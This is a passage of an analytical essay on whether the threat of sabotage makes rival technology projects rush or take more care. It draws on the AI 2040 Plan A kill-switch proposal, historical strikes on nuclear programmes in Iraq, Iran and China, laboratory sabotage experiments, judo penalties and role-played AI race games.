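Stored-up speed is a central difficulty for *AI 2040: Plan A*, a detailed scenario that the AI Futures Project published in 2026 as a recommendation rather than a forecast. In the scenario, the United States and China delay superintelligence so that it arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. In Gan's summary, the two countries make their agreement in 2029, pause in 2035 once AI matches the best human experts, and resume in 2040.

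80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* interviews the project's head, Daniel Kokotajlo, about the principles behind it. Governments would forbid rapid, automated AI research. Data centres that train the most advanced models would publish their methods, including their safety techniques, so everyone could learn from them and spot dangerous practices. Several companies in several countries would reach similar levels of capability. Progress would be reversible if the deal broke down.

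Reversibility would depend on each country being able to sabotage the other's new data centres. Each would hold kill switches for the other's centres, or the countries would build them on foreign soil, with American ones in Mongolia and Chinese ones in Canada, for example. According to *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, a rival could then destroy them without bloodshed or starting a world war. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, calls the arrangement mutually assured compute destruction and describes it as a version of MAIM.

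The plan avoids some of the objections to MAIM. The owner consents to the threat in advance, the target is clear, and an attack kills nobody, so the attacker has less reason to hesitate. The collapse of the deal, rather than careless work, still triggers the attack. But because the plan requires laboratories to publish what they do, governments would at least have the information they needed to treat dangerous practices as a violation.

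Without the kill switches, a collapse of the deal could be very dangerous. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* points out that the deal holds back software from about 2030 while compute keeps growing, about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. If the deal then fails, all that compute becomes available for the rapid automated research the deal was meant to prevent.

If quadrupling research compute doubles the pace of research, as Gan assumes, these figures imply that development that would have taken 18 months in 2030 would take about three months in 2033 and about ten days in 2040.

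Whether this undoes the benefit depends on how useful safety research is while capabilities stand still. If the deal collapses in 2033, the world will have had three years of safety research on restrained systems but lost 15 of the 18 months in which it would have studied more advanced ones. The exchange is worthwhile if researchers learn at least 42 per cent as much from a month studying restrained systems as from a month studying more advanced ones. If the deal lasts until 2040, 15 per cent is enough. These break-even points include only what researchers learn, not whether anyone has time to use it. In a ten-day leap, nobody would have time to notice that a test had failed and act on it.

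Kill switches would remove most of the stored-up speed, so the years of safety research would still be a net gain. They could also slow Gan's clock, which runs because compute grows during a pause. If cheating were found in time and everything the cheat had built since the agreement were destroyed, the cheat would have no more computers than on the first day.

The plan's supporters think secret computers are manageable. They estimate that about 99 per cent of AI-relevant compute sits in large data centres that governments could declare, and that a covert project running on smuggled chips could not keep up with the open ones. This is reasonable while the open projects exist, but if compute grows 10,000-fold by 2040 and the kill switches then destroy all the declared additions, a government that had hidden 1 per cent of the total would own about 100 times as much compute as the whole world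 had when the deal began.

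## What attacked nuclear programmes did next

Nuclear programmes are the closest historical example of a risky technology developed under threat of attack. According to Fuhrmann's *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs*, governments have targeted nuclear facilities more than a dozen times since 1941. They have used bombers, commandos and a computer worm. If the models are right, a threatened programme might rush to finish, spend more on protection, or slow down to avoid provoking an attack.

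Safety is harder to trace, because the word covers two different activities. Engineers try to prevent accidents, such as a meltdown or a leak of uranium gas. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear watchdog, mainly check that nobody diverts material to weapons. A government can shut out the inspectors and still run its reactors carefully, or let them into a badly maintained plant. In the models, s is the share of effort spent on preventing catastrophe, which corresponds to the engineers' work, but historians and intelligence agencies have mostly written about the inspectors.

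### Iraq after the raid on Osirak

In 1975, France agreed to supply Iraq with a research reactor, later known as Osirak, which Israel feared would make plutonium for a bomb. Reiter (2005), in *Preventive Attacks Against Nuclear Programs and the "Success" at Osiraq*, recounts that Israeli agents damaged the reactor's core in France in 1979 and may have murdered three engineers who worked for Iraq. On 7 June 1981, before the reactor had ever run, eight Israeli aircraft destroyed it in less than two minutes.

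Iranian aircraft had raided Iraq's reactor site in 1980, and by the time of the Israeli attack Iraq had protected it with earth banks and camouflage nets, according to a CIA assessment, *The Iraqi Nuclear Program* (1983). Iraq was also trying to buy blast-proof doors, explosives detectors and a perimeter security system. These efforts did not save the reactor, though many of its underground parts survived with little damage.

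Historians disagree about how serious Iraq was about building a bomb before the raid. Braut-Hegghammer (2011), in *Revisiting Osirak*, concludes from new Iraqi sources that the attack triggered a covert weapons programme that had not existed before. USC Dornsife quotes Braut-Hegghammer as calling the earlier effort "both directionless and disorganized". Reiter, however, relies on a memoir by the Iraqi physicist Khidhir Hamza for the claim that in December 1979 Saddam Hussein ordered his scientists to build a bomb.

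The accounts agree that Iraq's nuclear effort grew after the attack. Braut-Hegghammer wrote, in an article quoted by the New Statesman, that by September 1981 Iraq had a secret weapons programme with its own staff and ample money. Saddam brought the physicist Jafar Dhia Jafar back from prison to work on it, and told him that Iraq would need something to deter Israel. Reiter writes that the programme grew from 400 scientists and $400 million to 7,000 scientists and $10 billion, increasing staff more than 17-fold and money 25-fold. The Modern War Institute's *Operation Opera Redux* describes a tenfold increase in both.

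These figures are uncertain. Much of the history comes from former insiders who contradict one another. The former weapons inspector David Albright, who once wrote an article with Hamza, later decided that Hamza had begun to exaggerate. Iraq was also at war with Iran until 1988, which gave it other reasons to want a bomb. Still, even a tenfold increase would be a large change for a programme that had lacked direction.

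Iraq also hid the programme. Jafar persuaded Saddam to stay in the Non-Proliferation Treaty, so that inspectors could confirm that Osirak was in ruins while the real work went on elsewhere. The KGB taught the Iraqis to disperse and disguise their factories, mask sources of heat, and build walls that would blow away in an explosion and leave the frame standing for quick repairs. The deception seems to have worked. Two years after the raid, the CIA noticed that Iraq was paying more attention to secrecy and physical security, but found "no identifiable nuclear weapon program".

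### How much time the raid bought

Some scholars believe the raid kept Iraq from getting a bomb before the Gulf War of 1991. Ephraim Kam of Tel Aviv University, cited by Israel National News, thinks Iraq would probably have had one before it invaded Kuwait in 1990 if Osirak had remained intact. Whether they are right depends largely on how quickly the reactor could have made plutonium. The table shows how long it would have taken to make 5 kilograms, enough for only the most sophisticated bomb design, based on the estimates Reiter collects.

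| Source of the estimate | Plutonium per year | Time to make 5 kg |
|---|---|---|
| CIA | 1 kg | 5 years |
| Iraqi scientists | 2 kg | 2.5 years |
| France | 4 kg | 15 months |
| Israel | 8 kg | 7.5 months |
| Jeremy Tamsett | 25 kg | 2.4 months |

Tamsett, whose defence of the raid Reiter considers the best so far, argues that it forced Iraq to switch from plutonium to enriched uranium, a route that proved too difficult. Reiter replies that 25 kilograms of plutonium a year is far too high a figure, and that inspectors would have prevented the diversion. Making enough plutonium for one weapon would have required about 1,200 movements of highly radioactive fuel rods, with French technicians on site every day. France could then have stopped supplying fuel.

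The uranium route was slow but not hopeless. By August 1990, Iraq had one working centrifuge, a machine that enriches uranium by spinning it as a gas, and it planned to build 1,000. Jafar expected enough material for one bomb by 1993 or 1994. Reiter adds that in 1991 Iraqi scientists still had several weapon design problems to solve, so even a stock of plutonium might not have given them a working bomb by then.

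Both sides are arguing about what Iraq would have done with an intact reactor, which nobody can observe. Braut-Hegghammer's mixed verdict seems the most convincing. The raid forced Iraq onto a slower and more difficult technical route, but it also made Iraq try much harder, and after ten years of inefficient work the country was on the threshold of a nuclear capability. A State Department assessment from August 1981, written within ten weeks of the raid, called the setback temporary and warned that the raid might have increased Iraq's interest in nuclear weapons, according to The Independent's *Israel's 1981 bombing of Iraq nuclear reactor* (2021).

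Very little is known about how Iraq guarded against accidents. The secret programme had no French technicians who might have noticed careless work. Iraqi engineers planned to build a second reactor with pumps and heat exchangers salvaged from the bombed one, but the project never got beyond theoretical studies. Reusing those parts could have been dangerous if they were damaged, but the plan is better evidence of a shortage of parts than of a decision to trade safety for speed.

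### Iran after Stuxnet

Stuxnet, a computer worm discovered in 2010, is widely attributed to the United States and Israel. Its apparent target was the centrifuges at Natanz, Iran's main enrichment plant at the time. It altered the frequencies that control motor speed, so that the machines would break without giving the operators an obvious sign of an attack.

In *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?*, the Institute for Science and International Security judged that the Stuxnet worm had failed if its makers wanted to destroy every centrifuge, but might have succeeded for a while if they wanted to break a limited number without being noticed. A later report, quoted by Dawn, found that Stuxnet slowed the expansion of Natanz in 2010 but did not delay the build-up of low-enriched uranium, which is used in power stations and can be enriched further for bombs.

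That stock grew from 839 kilograms in 2008 to 8,271 in 2013, according to the Cato Institute, which works out at about 58 per cent a year. The institute also quotes the political scientist Jon Lindsay's view that Stuxnet caused at best a temporary slowdown in enrichment. The stock would have kept growing even if enrichment had slowed, so these figures can't rule out a slowdown. At the average rate for those five years, losing a quarter of one year's output would have set Iran back three months but reduced the final stock by less than 5 per cent.

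Barzashka (2013), in *Are Cyber-Weapons Effective?*, goes further than Lindsay and argues that the attack may have helped Iran. Using IAEA data, she found that the number of centrifuges rose after the worm's discovery (Physics Today, *Stuxnet may have helped more than harmed Iran's nuclear program*, 2013). She allows that growth might have been faster without the attack, but sees no sign of a setback during the period. In Infosecurity Magazine's *Did Stuxnet help rather than hinder Iran's nuclear program?*, she argues that the worm made the Iranians more careful about protecting their plants. It also led other governments to believe that the programme was in trouble, she argues, which allowed Iran to make progress quietly.

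Her evidence for more protection is stronger than her evidence for a net benefit, because nobody knows how quickly Natanz would have grown without the worm. Neither shows that Iran rushed. An attack can't make its victims hurry to finish before the next one if they mistake it for ordinary breakdowns, and it might even slow them down while they look for the fault. After the worm was discovered, Iran had good reason to check its control software. Those checks could also have caught dangerous errors, so some of the spending on security may have improved safety too. The studies can't confirm this because they measure centrifuges and uranium.

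### Iran's restraint before 2025

Iran's programme in 2003 shows the clearest sign of slowing down under threat. Iran's leaders had watched Israel bomb Osirak, and they paused their work on turning nuclear material into a weapon when the United States invaded Iraq, according to *What Comes After the 12-Day War*. At around the same time, Iran declared its enrichment work to the IAEA. The Arms Control Association's *Is There a Way to Rebuild IAEA Safeguards in Iran?* reports that inspectors later carried out hundreds of inspections a year, which took more than 1,000 person-days.

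The threat of invasion was probably not the only reason, since opponents of the regime had revealed Natanz the year before. In October 2003, Iran also promised Britain, France and Germany that it would suspend enrichment, but it resumed enriching uranium in early 2006. It still held back from building a weapon, the step most likely to bring an attack. It also built one of its enrichment plants, Fordow, inside a mountain, and by the time of the 2025 strikes it was building deeper halls at Natanz on the same model, according to The Cipher Brief.

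By 2023, Iran could have built a bomb fairly quickly if it had chosen to. Brewer (2026), in *What Good Is a Nuclear Threshold Capability?*, explains why a country might stop at that point. Enemies may avoid escalating a conflict if they fear that the country will respond by finishing its bomb. But the same capability gives them a reason to strike before the bomb is finished. Brewer regards the attacks of June 2025 as proof that the strategy failed, though he doesn't think the failure was inevitable.

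By February 2025, intelligence agencies had apparently detected a team of Iranian scientists looking for a faster and cruder way to build a weapon, according to CSIS's *Disruption or Dismantlement*. Four months earlier, Israel had destroyed a building where it suspected that Iran had resumed research on explosives. The waiting-time model would predict a faster, cruder design from a project that expects an attack and hopes that finishing will protect it. But exploring such a design doesn't mean that Iran had chosen to build it, and American officials maintained that Iran had not restarted its weapons work.

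### Iran after the strikes of June 2025

Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites on 13 June 2025, and the United States joined during the 12-day war that followed. The strikes knocked out nearly 22,000 centrifuges (Iran International, *June strikes destroyed 22,000 Iranian centrifuges, think tank says*, 2025) and left no visible way to make weapons-grade uranium at the three sites involved. In the short run, this was a much larger setback than Stuxnet.

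It is harder to tell whether it slowed the whole programme. Murphy (2026) reported on 19 November, in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites*, that Iran had not said what happened to its highly enriched uranium, some of it close to weapons grade. The IAEA also hasn't been able to inspect another enrichment plant, at Isfahan. Iran declared the plant on 12 June 2025, and inspectors planned to visit on 13 June, the day the bombing began. According to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026), the agency still doesn't know exactly where the plant is or whether it contains nuclear material.

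Iran suspended its cooperation with the IAEA after the strikes. It later let inspectors return to undamaged sites but, citing security, kept them away from the bombed ones (Arms Control Association, *The Trump Administration Must Prioritize Verification in Iran Talks*). In February 2026, satellite images showed regular activity at the bombed enrichment sites that the inspectors could not explain (Bloomberg Government covered their report in *Iran Seen Carrying Out Activity at Bombed Nuclear Sites* (2026)). The next war began on 28 February, and attacks again hit nuclear facilities. As of November, inspectors had visited only the undamaged Bushehr power station in the previous quarter.

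One reason Iran gives for keeping the bombed sites closed is an American reward for information about its nuclear work, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and European Powers Press Iran to Restore IAEA Site Access* (2026). Whether or not that is the real reason, a state that has just been bombed has cause to worry about who will see what inspectors find. The careful project in the removal example had the same problem, because openness made it easier to attack.

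Iran also kept working to protect its programme. It has been digging a large tunnel complex under Pickaxe Mountain, near Natanz, and the strikes of June 2025 apparently did not hit the complex. Five months later, the tunnels themselves seemed nearly finished, according to the Institute for Science and International Security's *Comprehensive Updated Assessment of Iranian Nuclear Sites*. Iran has said it will assemble advanced centrifuges there, and the institute thinks the site could also hold an enrichment plant.

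After the strikes, Iran became less open about its nuclear programme and kept hardening its sites. Nobody outside Iran can say whether the strikes made it speed up, slow down or give up, and the missing uranium may be under rubble or in a new plant.

### China moves inland and underground

China's programme faced threats but no strike. Braut-Hegghammer's policy brief for the Belfer Center, *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure*, notes that the United States considered attacking it during the Cold War. In 1964, the year of China's first nuclear test, its leaders began moving vital industries deep inland because they feared American and later Soviet attacks. This campaign was called the Third Front.

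The most extreme of the nuclear projects was Plant 816, a plutonium reactor inside a mountain at Fuling, near Chongqing. Construction began in 1967 and employed about 60,000 people. The government abandoned the plant in 1984, having spent some 740 million yuan and produced no plutonium there. China had meanwhile built another, less heavily protected plutonium plant at Guangyuan in Sichuan, which started up in the 1970s.

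The protection was expensive and extremely slow, but it did not delay the weapons, because the older enrichment plant at Lanzhou kept running. China tested a hydrogen bomb in June 1967, less than three years after its first atomic bomb. That pace may mean China rushed, though its leaders had wanted a hydrogen bomb anyway.

China also shows that finishing a bomb doesn't always end the danger of attack. Soviet officials hinted at a strike in 1969, five years after the first Chinese test, and the digging at Fuling went on for another 15 years. In the waiting-time model, a project that expects attacks to continue after its launch has less reason to hurry.

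### Rushing, hardening or slowing

The table gives a judgement on how far each case supports the three responses. It also includes Syria, where Israel destroyed a suspected reactor at al-Kibar in 2007.

| Case | Rushing | Hardening | Slowing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq after 1981 | Partly: far more effort, on a slower route | Yes | No |
| Iran after 2003 | No | Yes | Yes: it paused weapon design, and suspended enrichment until 2006 |
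| Iran after Stuxnet | No clear sign | Yes | Briefly, because of the damage |
| Iran after June 2025 | Unknown | Yes | At the bombed plants, because of the damage |
| China from 1964 | Possibly | Yes, at great cost | No |
| Syria after 2007 | No | No clear sign | Yes: it did not rebuild |

Hardening is the most common response, but it is also the easiest to see, because satellites can photograph tunnel entrances. A decision to skip a safety test leaves no such evidence. The even race assumes a fixed budget, but Iraq's whole budget grew after the attack. In the main hardening example, a budget one-third larger would have restored safety to its original 0.67. If Reiter's figures are even roughly right, Iraq could therefore have paid for secrecy, dispersal and speed without cutting precautions, though it's unclear whether it did.

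The evidence for rushing is weaker than one might expect from the models. In the waiting-time model, a threat of attack makes the most difference to a project with no close rival. Iraq and Iran roughly fit that description, and both could hope that a finished bomb would deter further attacks. Saddam expressed this hope directly in his remark to Jafar. But the Iraqi programme rushed only in that it hired more people and spent more money. Nobody has shown that it finished any stage sooner by taking a greater risk of an accident.

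Iran's pause in weapons work in 2003 is the best evidence that a threat can produce restraint. But Iran was responding to its enemies' fear of a weapon, not to the danger of an accident. This agrees with the analysis of conditional threats, in which a project becomes more careful only about whatever the attacker watches. The strikes of 2025 may have weakened other governments' incentive for restraint, because Iran lost its enrichment plants even though, in the American assessment, it had not resumed its weapons work. The attackers could reply that Iran had come much too close to a bomb, but a government deciding whether to stop short of one would still have to judge how close it could get without being attacked.

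Braut-Hegghammer suggests in a policy brief that the response depends on how advanced the programme is. A state just starting a programme may find it too expensive to rebuild and struggle to find new suppliers. A state that has mastered every step of making nuclear material knows how to rebuild quickly and has officials and scientists with careers to protect, so an attack may speed up its programme. Attacks on programmes between these two stages have mixed results. Syria fits the first description, and Iraq perhaps the middle one. Braut-Hegghammer wrote in 2011 that an attack on Iran might hasten an Iranian bomb, and that prediction remains untested after two wars.

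### Accidents

The attacks have themselves created accident risks. During the strikes of June 2025, the IAEA ran its emergency centre around the clock and tracked radiation levels at the sites. When the next war began, the agency's first concern was again possible radiological emergencies, its director general told the board in March (IAEA (2026)). In June, he described a drone strike in May that damaged an electrical installation at the Barakah nuclear power station in the United Arab Emirates and left the station needing backup diesel generators (IAEA (2026)). Because attackers impose these dangers, they are weak evidence of how much care a threatened programme takes with its own work.

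Attackers sometimes try to limit such dangers. Israel destroyed Osirak before the reactor had run, so the bombing could not scatter the radioactive products of a working core. According to The Cipher Brief, the saboteurs at Natanz avoided explosives in both the Stuxnet attack and a 2021 attack on the plant's power supply to avoid dispersing uranium.

If enemies hesitate to bomb a site full of radioactive material, a programme can protect itself by bringing that material in early, perhaps before the plant is ready for it. The threat of attack would then encourage programmes to take risks with safety, as it did in the even race, where careful projects were easier targets. There is no evidence that Iraq or Iran brought material in early for this reason, and the uranium stored at Iran's enrichment plants did not prevent the strikes of 2025.

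The loss of inspectors isn't a reliable measure of accident safety either. An accident in Iran would probably be worst at Bushehr, a working power reactor, and that is the one place inspectors still visited in late 2026. They can't visit the bombed enrichment plants, but a plant with no working centrifuges may also have less that can go wrong. Iran's safety, s, could have risen or fallen, even though measuring it by inspections would suggest that it had collapsed.

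The published debate has been about how far attacks delayed the bomb. Testing the models properly would require records of how many people a programme assigned to radiation protection before and after an attack, how often it halted work after a fault, and which tests it dropped. Such records may exist for Iraq, where the government fell in 2003.

### How attackers choose their targets

*Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, by Fuhrmann and Kreps, compiles data on every case between 1941 and 2000 in which one country attacked another's nuclear facilities or seriously considered doing so. The data therefore include attacks that were considered but never carried out, such as the American plans against China.

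They find that states are more likely to attack when they believe the other country might use nuclear weapons or behave aggressively in other ways. The prospect of military retaliation or international condemnation does not seem to deter them. States will accept serious consequences if they feel threatened enough.

This suggests that attackers have chosen their targets by what they feared a government would do with a bomb. A country could not have protected itself by making laboratory accidents less likely, so in the terms of the even race, these threats were close to unconditional, though far from random.

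Fuhrmann and Kreps' finding on retaliation may not carry over to AI powers such as the United States and China. Both have nuclear weapons, and none of the countries bombed in the cases above did. Braut-Hegghammer also notes that states have struck enemies suspected of developing a nuclear option, not enemies about to acquire a weapon. If the finding does carry over, it seems to count against the argument that fear of reprisals would prevent sabotage between AI powers.

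The effects of an attack are also hard to measure when attackers mostly target the governments most determined to build a bomb. Suppose that 50 governments are determined and 50 are less committed. Without an attack, 60 per cent of the determined governments succeed and 10 per cent of the others do. An attack halves a programme's chance of success. If attackers hit 40 of the determined programmes and 10 of the others, 25 per cent of the attacked programmes succeed, compared with 20 per cent of the rest. Someone comparing only those two rates would wrongly conclude that attacks help programmes succeed.

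The bias could also run the other way. Attackers may prefer targets that are easy to destroy, such as a single reactor with no spare parts, and leave alone programmes that could recover quickly. Attacks would then look more effective than they would be against a typical programme. Comparing one country before and after an attack avoids some of these problems, but other pressures changed as well. Iraq was at war with Iran from 1980 to 1988, and Iran was later under sanctions.

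### Few close races, and no shared catastrophe

Even with perfect data, the nuclear cases would leave some of the models' main predictions untested, because few of the programmes were in a close race. In the models, the chance of winning by default encourages extra care in an even race. Israel already had nuclear weapons when it bombed Iraq, so neither side could win by default, and this effect could not have appeared in Iraq.

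The atomic race of the Second World War is a closer parallel. In 1942 and 1943, Norwegian saboteurs attacked the plant at Vemork that supplied heavy water to the German programme. The Americans, who were in fact well ahead, might have felt able to slow down and take more care. But Daniel Ellsberg's observation about unnecessary risks late in the war suggests that they would have hurried anyway. Iran and Iraq attacked each other's nuclear sites in the 1980s, but neither was close to finishing a weapon.

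A country also loses less by coming second in a nuclear race. Several countries have nuclear weapons, and the second to get them still gained a powerful deterrent. A technology that gave its first owner lasting control over everyone else would put the follower under more pressure and give it a stronger reason to attack.

The last difference is that a catastrophe in the models ruins the prize for everyone, whereas a reactor accident usually does the most harm to the country that runs the reactor, even though fallout can cross borders. This difference has a fairly small effect on the racers' own incentives. If a catastrophe in the even race harmed only the project that caused it, and enmity were one half, the risk per launch would fall from 20 to 17 per cent. Losing would become a little more attractive, because a rival's failure would no longer hurt the loser. At full enmity, the risk would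 stay the same, because losing is then as bad as a catastrophe.

A nuclear programme that cut its precautions by a tenth under threat of attack would mainly endanger its own workers and neighbours, and historians might never notice the cut. A cut of the same size in a project that could cause a global catastrophe would endanger everyone, including people outside the race.

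## Experiments with sabotage in contests and AI race games

Experimenters can record every choice a participant makes, whereas nobody recorded how carefully Iraq's engineers worked after 1981. Economists have run many contests in which people compete for small sums of money and can damage a rival's work as well as do their own. AI policy researchers have run role-played races in which teams act as governments and companies. These races are closer to the problem of safety but less well controlled than the contests.

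### Effort and sabotage for a prize

In *Sabotage in Tournaments* (2009; revised journal version 2011), Harbring and Irlenbusch had 336 students play for money in groups of four. In each of 30 rounds, one member of the group acted as the employer and offered the other three a contract, which set their total pay and the gap between the winner's prize and the two losers' prizes. Each worker then chose a level of effort between 0 and 100 and a level of sabotage between 0 and 50. Each unit of effort raised the worker's own output by one, and each unit of sabotage lowered each rival's output by one. The computer added a random number between −60 and 60 to each worker's output to represent luck, and the worker with the highest output won.

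In equilibrium, an extra unit of either activity raises a worker's chance of winning by 1/120, so with a prize gap of Δ it is worth Δ/120. Effort e cost e²/70 and sabotage s cost s²/20. A worker who only wants money therefore stops where 2e/70 and 2s/20 both equal Δ/120, which gives

e = 7Δ/24 and s = Δ/12.

Rivals' sabotage does not appear in the formula for effort. All three workers expect to lose the same amount of output, so their relative positions don't change. As in the neutral case, the threat makes everyone poorer but gives nobody a reason to work more or less.

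The table compares these predictions with the rises that the students' choices showed, relative to rounds with equal pay.

| Prize gap | Predicted rise in effort | Actual rise | Predicted rise in sabotage | Actual rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 48 | 14 | 7.1 | 4 | 4.4 |
| 96 | 28 | 13.4 | 8 | 5.3 |
| 144 | 42 | 17.6 | 12 | 6.4 |
| 192 | 56 | 20.9 | 16 | 8.2 |

Larger prize gaps produced more effort and more sabotage, as Lazear's theory predicts, but the response was less than half as strong as predicted. The smallest prize gap produced more than half of the total rise in sabotage, and larger gaps added little. Students did some damage even when pay was equal and sabotage could only cost them money, averaging 5.7 units in the main treatment.

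This makes narrowing the prize gap a weaker remedy than in the even race, where halving enmity almost eliminated sabotage. According to the regressions, halving the largest gap would have cut sabotage by only about a fifth, and effort by about as much.

In the main treatment, which described everything in neutral words, workers averaged 34.3 units of effort and 9.5 of sabotage. Each worker had two rivals, so sabotage destroyed 19 units of output per worker, more than half of what effort had produced.

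Two changes to the setting reduced sabotage. When the instructions described a workplace and called the activity "sabotage", the average fell from 9.5 to 7.1. When all four players could send each other text messages, it fell to 4.4 and effort rose to 43.6. Groups often used the messages to agree on high, equal pay in return for hard work. But in the last round, communication no longer had a measurable effect. It may also fail near the end of a race with a decisive winner, when rivals may expect no later rounds in which to reward good behaviour.

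Employers in the experiment seem to have understood the problem. They offered unequal prizes about 85 per cent of the time when sabotage was impossible, but only 59 per cent in the main treatment. Harbring and Irlenbusch describe a similar result by Falk, Fehr and Huffman. Participants in that study could destroy a rival's entire output, which is closer to removing the rival than to setting them back. They attacked less often when the prize gap was small, and employers responded by choosing smaller gaps.

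### A free foul in judo

Outside the laboratory, people usually hide sabotage, so most field evidence comes from sport. *Sabotage in Tournaments* (Balafoutas, Lindner and Sutter, 2012) studied 1,422 fights at the judo world championships of 2007 and 2009. Referees give a penalty called a shido for illegal ways of blocking an attack, such as bending back the opponent's fingers to break a grip. Until 2009, the first shido gave the opponent a small score, but from 2009 it brought only a warning.

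| | 2007 | 2009 |
|---|---|---|
| Average penalties per fighter | 0.46 | 0.99 |
| Fighters with no penalty | 66% | 42% |
| Fighters with two or more | 10% | 30% |
| Average time to a fighter's first penalty | 139 seconds | 107 seconds |
| Fights that a penalty decided | 11% | 17% |

The rise in second and third penalties is surprising, because those were punished as heavily as before. Fighters may have added the free foul to the ones they would have committed anyway. In 2007, 34 per cent of fighters committed at least one foul that helped their opponent's score. In 2009, 30 per cent did, although it now took two fouls.

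The number of penalties had been falling before the change, so a long-term trend does not explain the increase. But the same reform abolished the lowest score for an attacking move, which may have led fighters to attack less, so the free foul may not account for the whole difference.

These experiments suggest that projects in a race would sabotage each other much more when they have little to lose by it, as with a cyberattack that nobody can trace and so nobody can punish. Deterring the first attack may also do more than prevent its direct damage, if those who have attacked once go on to attack again.

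Judo fighters fouled more against highly ranked opponents, and weaker fighters fouled slightly more than strong ones. The first finding fits the usual view that people mostly sabotage the most able contestants, but fighters may also foul strong opponents more because those opponents attack more. Judo also can't show whom people choose to sabotage, because each fighter has only one opponent and such a choice requires at least three contestants.

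### Holding back to avoid the lead

In *Information Policy in Tournaments with Sabotage*, Gürtler, Münster and Nieken (2013) studied contests with several stages. Contestants have most reason to sabotage whoever leads after the early stages, because the leader is their most dangerous rival. Those who foresee this may hold back early to avoid becoming the target. The researchers proposed hiding the intermediate results so that rivals don't know whom to sabotage. In their experiment, this increased early effort.

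*Sabotage in Contests* (Chowdhury and Gürtler, 2015), a survey of the economics literature, adds that these contests had three players and that leaders did suffer more sabotage in the final round. The survey cites several other studies in which the expectation of sabotage reduced effort. In one by Carpenter and colleagues, participants judged each other's output, marked their rivals down, and put in less effort because they expected the same treatment. In another, by Charness and colleagues, pay was fixed and participants learned only how they ranked. Some still paid to damage others' results, and effort fell.

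An employer regards lost effort as the main harm of sabotage. Chowdhury and Gürtler point out that lost effort can be a benefit where the effort is wasteful, as when companies spend money lobbying for the same licence. Speed in a dangerous race is similar, and a leader who slows down for fear of attack may benefit everyone.

The even race shows the possible benefit. Suppose that a saboteur sees only speed, and destroys the winner just before launch with a probability of k times the winner's share of the two projects' total speed. If the attack succeeds, nobody launches. Each project's equilibrium speed is then

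x = (1 − k) / (3 − 2k).

With k at 0.4, two equal projects each face a 20 per cent chance of attack if they win, and safety rises from 0.67 to 0.73. If the projects hide their speed and the saboteur attacks one winner in five, safety returns to 0.67. Hiding who is ahead would therefore make this race less safe, even though it is good advice for an employer.

The calculation assumes that when a project puts less effort into speed, it puts the difference into safety. The experiments can't test that assumption, because a participant who works less keeps the money or rests, and nothing in the contest corresponds to testing a product more thoroughly.

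### Retaliation and suspicion

Chowdhury and Gürtler report that contestants retaliate against those who sabotage them, and that the threat of retaliation deters some sabotage. To retaliate, contestants must know who attacked them and meet that person again. In *An Experimental Test of Sabotage in Tournaments*, Vandegrift and Yavas (2010) found that participants in a contest based on a real task chose sabotage less often when they faced the same opponent repeatedly than when their opponents changed. However, sabotage did not fall by every measure, and low-ability participants performed worse when they kept the same opponent.

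The survey also describes an experiment by Bolle, Tan and Zizzo in which players could answer retaliation with more retaliation, and the destruction tended to escalate over time.

Uncertainty about the opponent also seems to affect sabotage. In *Gender differences in sabotage*, Dato and Nieken (2020) found that men sabotaged their opponents considerably more than women did, although both performed about equally well at the task. They attribute the difference to uncertainty about whether the opponent would sabotage. If people sabotage partly because they expect sabotage, secrecy between rival projects could encourage attacks even where neither side had planned any. Students in a laboratory are very different from an intelligence service, but Arnold's worry about states striking first on weak evidence follows the same logic.

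Close contests may be the most prone to sabotage. Chowdhury and Gürtler cite a study of British horse races, in which officials make the better horses carry extra weight. These handicaps made races closer but also increased dangerous riding and blocking. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, close races already have the least safety.

### Role-played races to advanced AI

The main evidence from role-playing comes from Intelligence Rising, a tabletop game about the development of advanced AI. Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2024), in *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics*, draw on 43 games that three of them ran between September 2020 and July 2024. Most games had 8 to 12 players, and at least 39 included people who worked in AI development or governance or were training to do so.

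Four teams usually play the United States, China and two technology companies. On each turn, a team takes up to two actions it invents, such as a treaty offer or a cyberattack, and divides its research capacity among projects, some of which make AI more capable and others safer. It can keep its choices secret. A team that reaches the most advanced level of AI can deploy it, and a dice roll then determines whether the system is safe. All the players can also lose together, a shared catastrophe that contest experiments lack.

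Cyber-espionage occurred in most games. Gruetzemacher and colleagues also report, without giving a count, that in "quite a few" games the team or bloc in second place attacked the leader to stop it from reaching the most advanced AI. In about a third of the most recent games, competition for computing power led China to seize Taiwan's chip factories by force.

In the observed games, no team delayed deployment because of an imminent safety concern, although the facilitator explicitly offered that choice in almost every game and many players knew the risks well. Players in company roles spent much of the game telling governments how important safety was, but often put little of their own research capacity into it until the end.

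Some of the attacks resembled a conditional threat. China sometimes responded with force when American companies neglected safety while racing each other. But careful projects were attacked too. Gruetzemacher and colleagues frequently saw strong safety efforts fail because a state that was behind started a conflict rather than live under its rival's values. As with MAIM, a state that fears domination has no reason to spare a rival for being careful. The researchers came to think a good outcome depended on an agreement guaranteeing each side's autonomy.

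Fighting tended to make matters worse. It destroyed data centres, teams lost researchers and safety work, and the survivors had a strong reason to deploy quickly. Disruption to the chip supply slowed progress but did not stop it, and sabotage had the same effect in the tabletop exercises that Abecassis had seen.

These observations fit the rush that the waiting model predicts and the harm that attacks do to safety work, but they can't show how much of the recklessness came from sabotage. Every game allowed attacks, so there is no comparison group without them. Companies raced each other hard in any case, and might have neglected safety just as much without the threat of attack.

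The game's structure may also have encouraged haste. Several teams often finished on the last turn, when waiting had little value if the players knew the game was about to end. The facilitators who judged the results of attacks also designed the game and wrote the paper. They filled in a record form for only 17 of the 43 games, so much of the account rests on memory. They acknowledge most of these limits. The absence of any safety delay is still hard to dismiss, since a delay is the kind of event a facilitator would remember.

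### An experiment with a choice of safety

No study described so far combines all the features that the question requires.

| Study | Sabotage | Choice of safety | Shared catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harbring and Irlenbusch | Yes | No | No |
| Balafoutas and colleagues | Yes | No | No |
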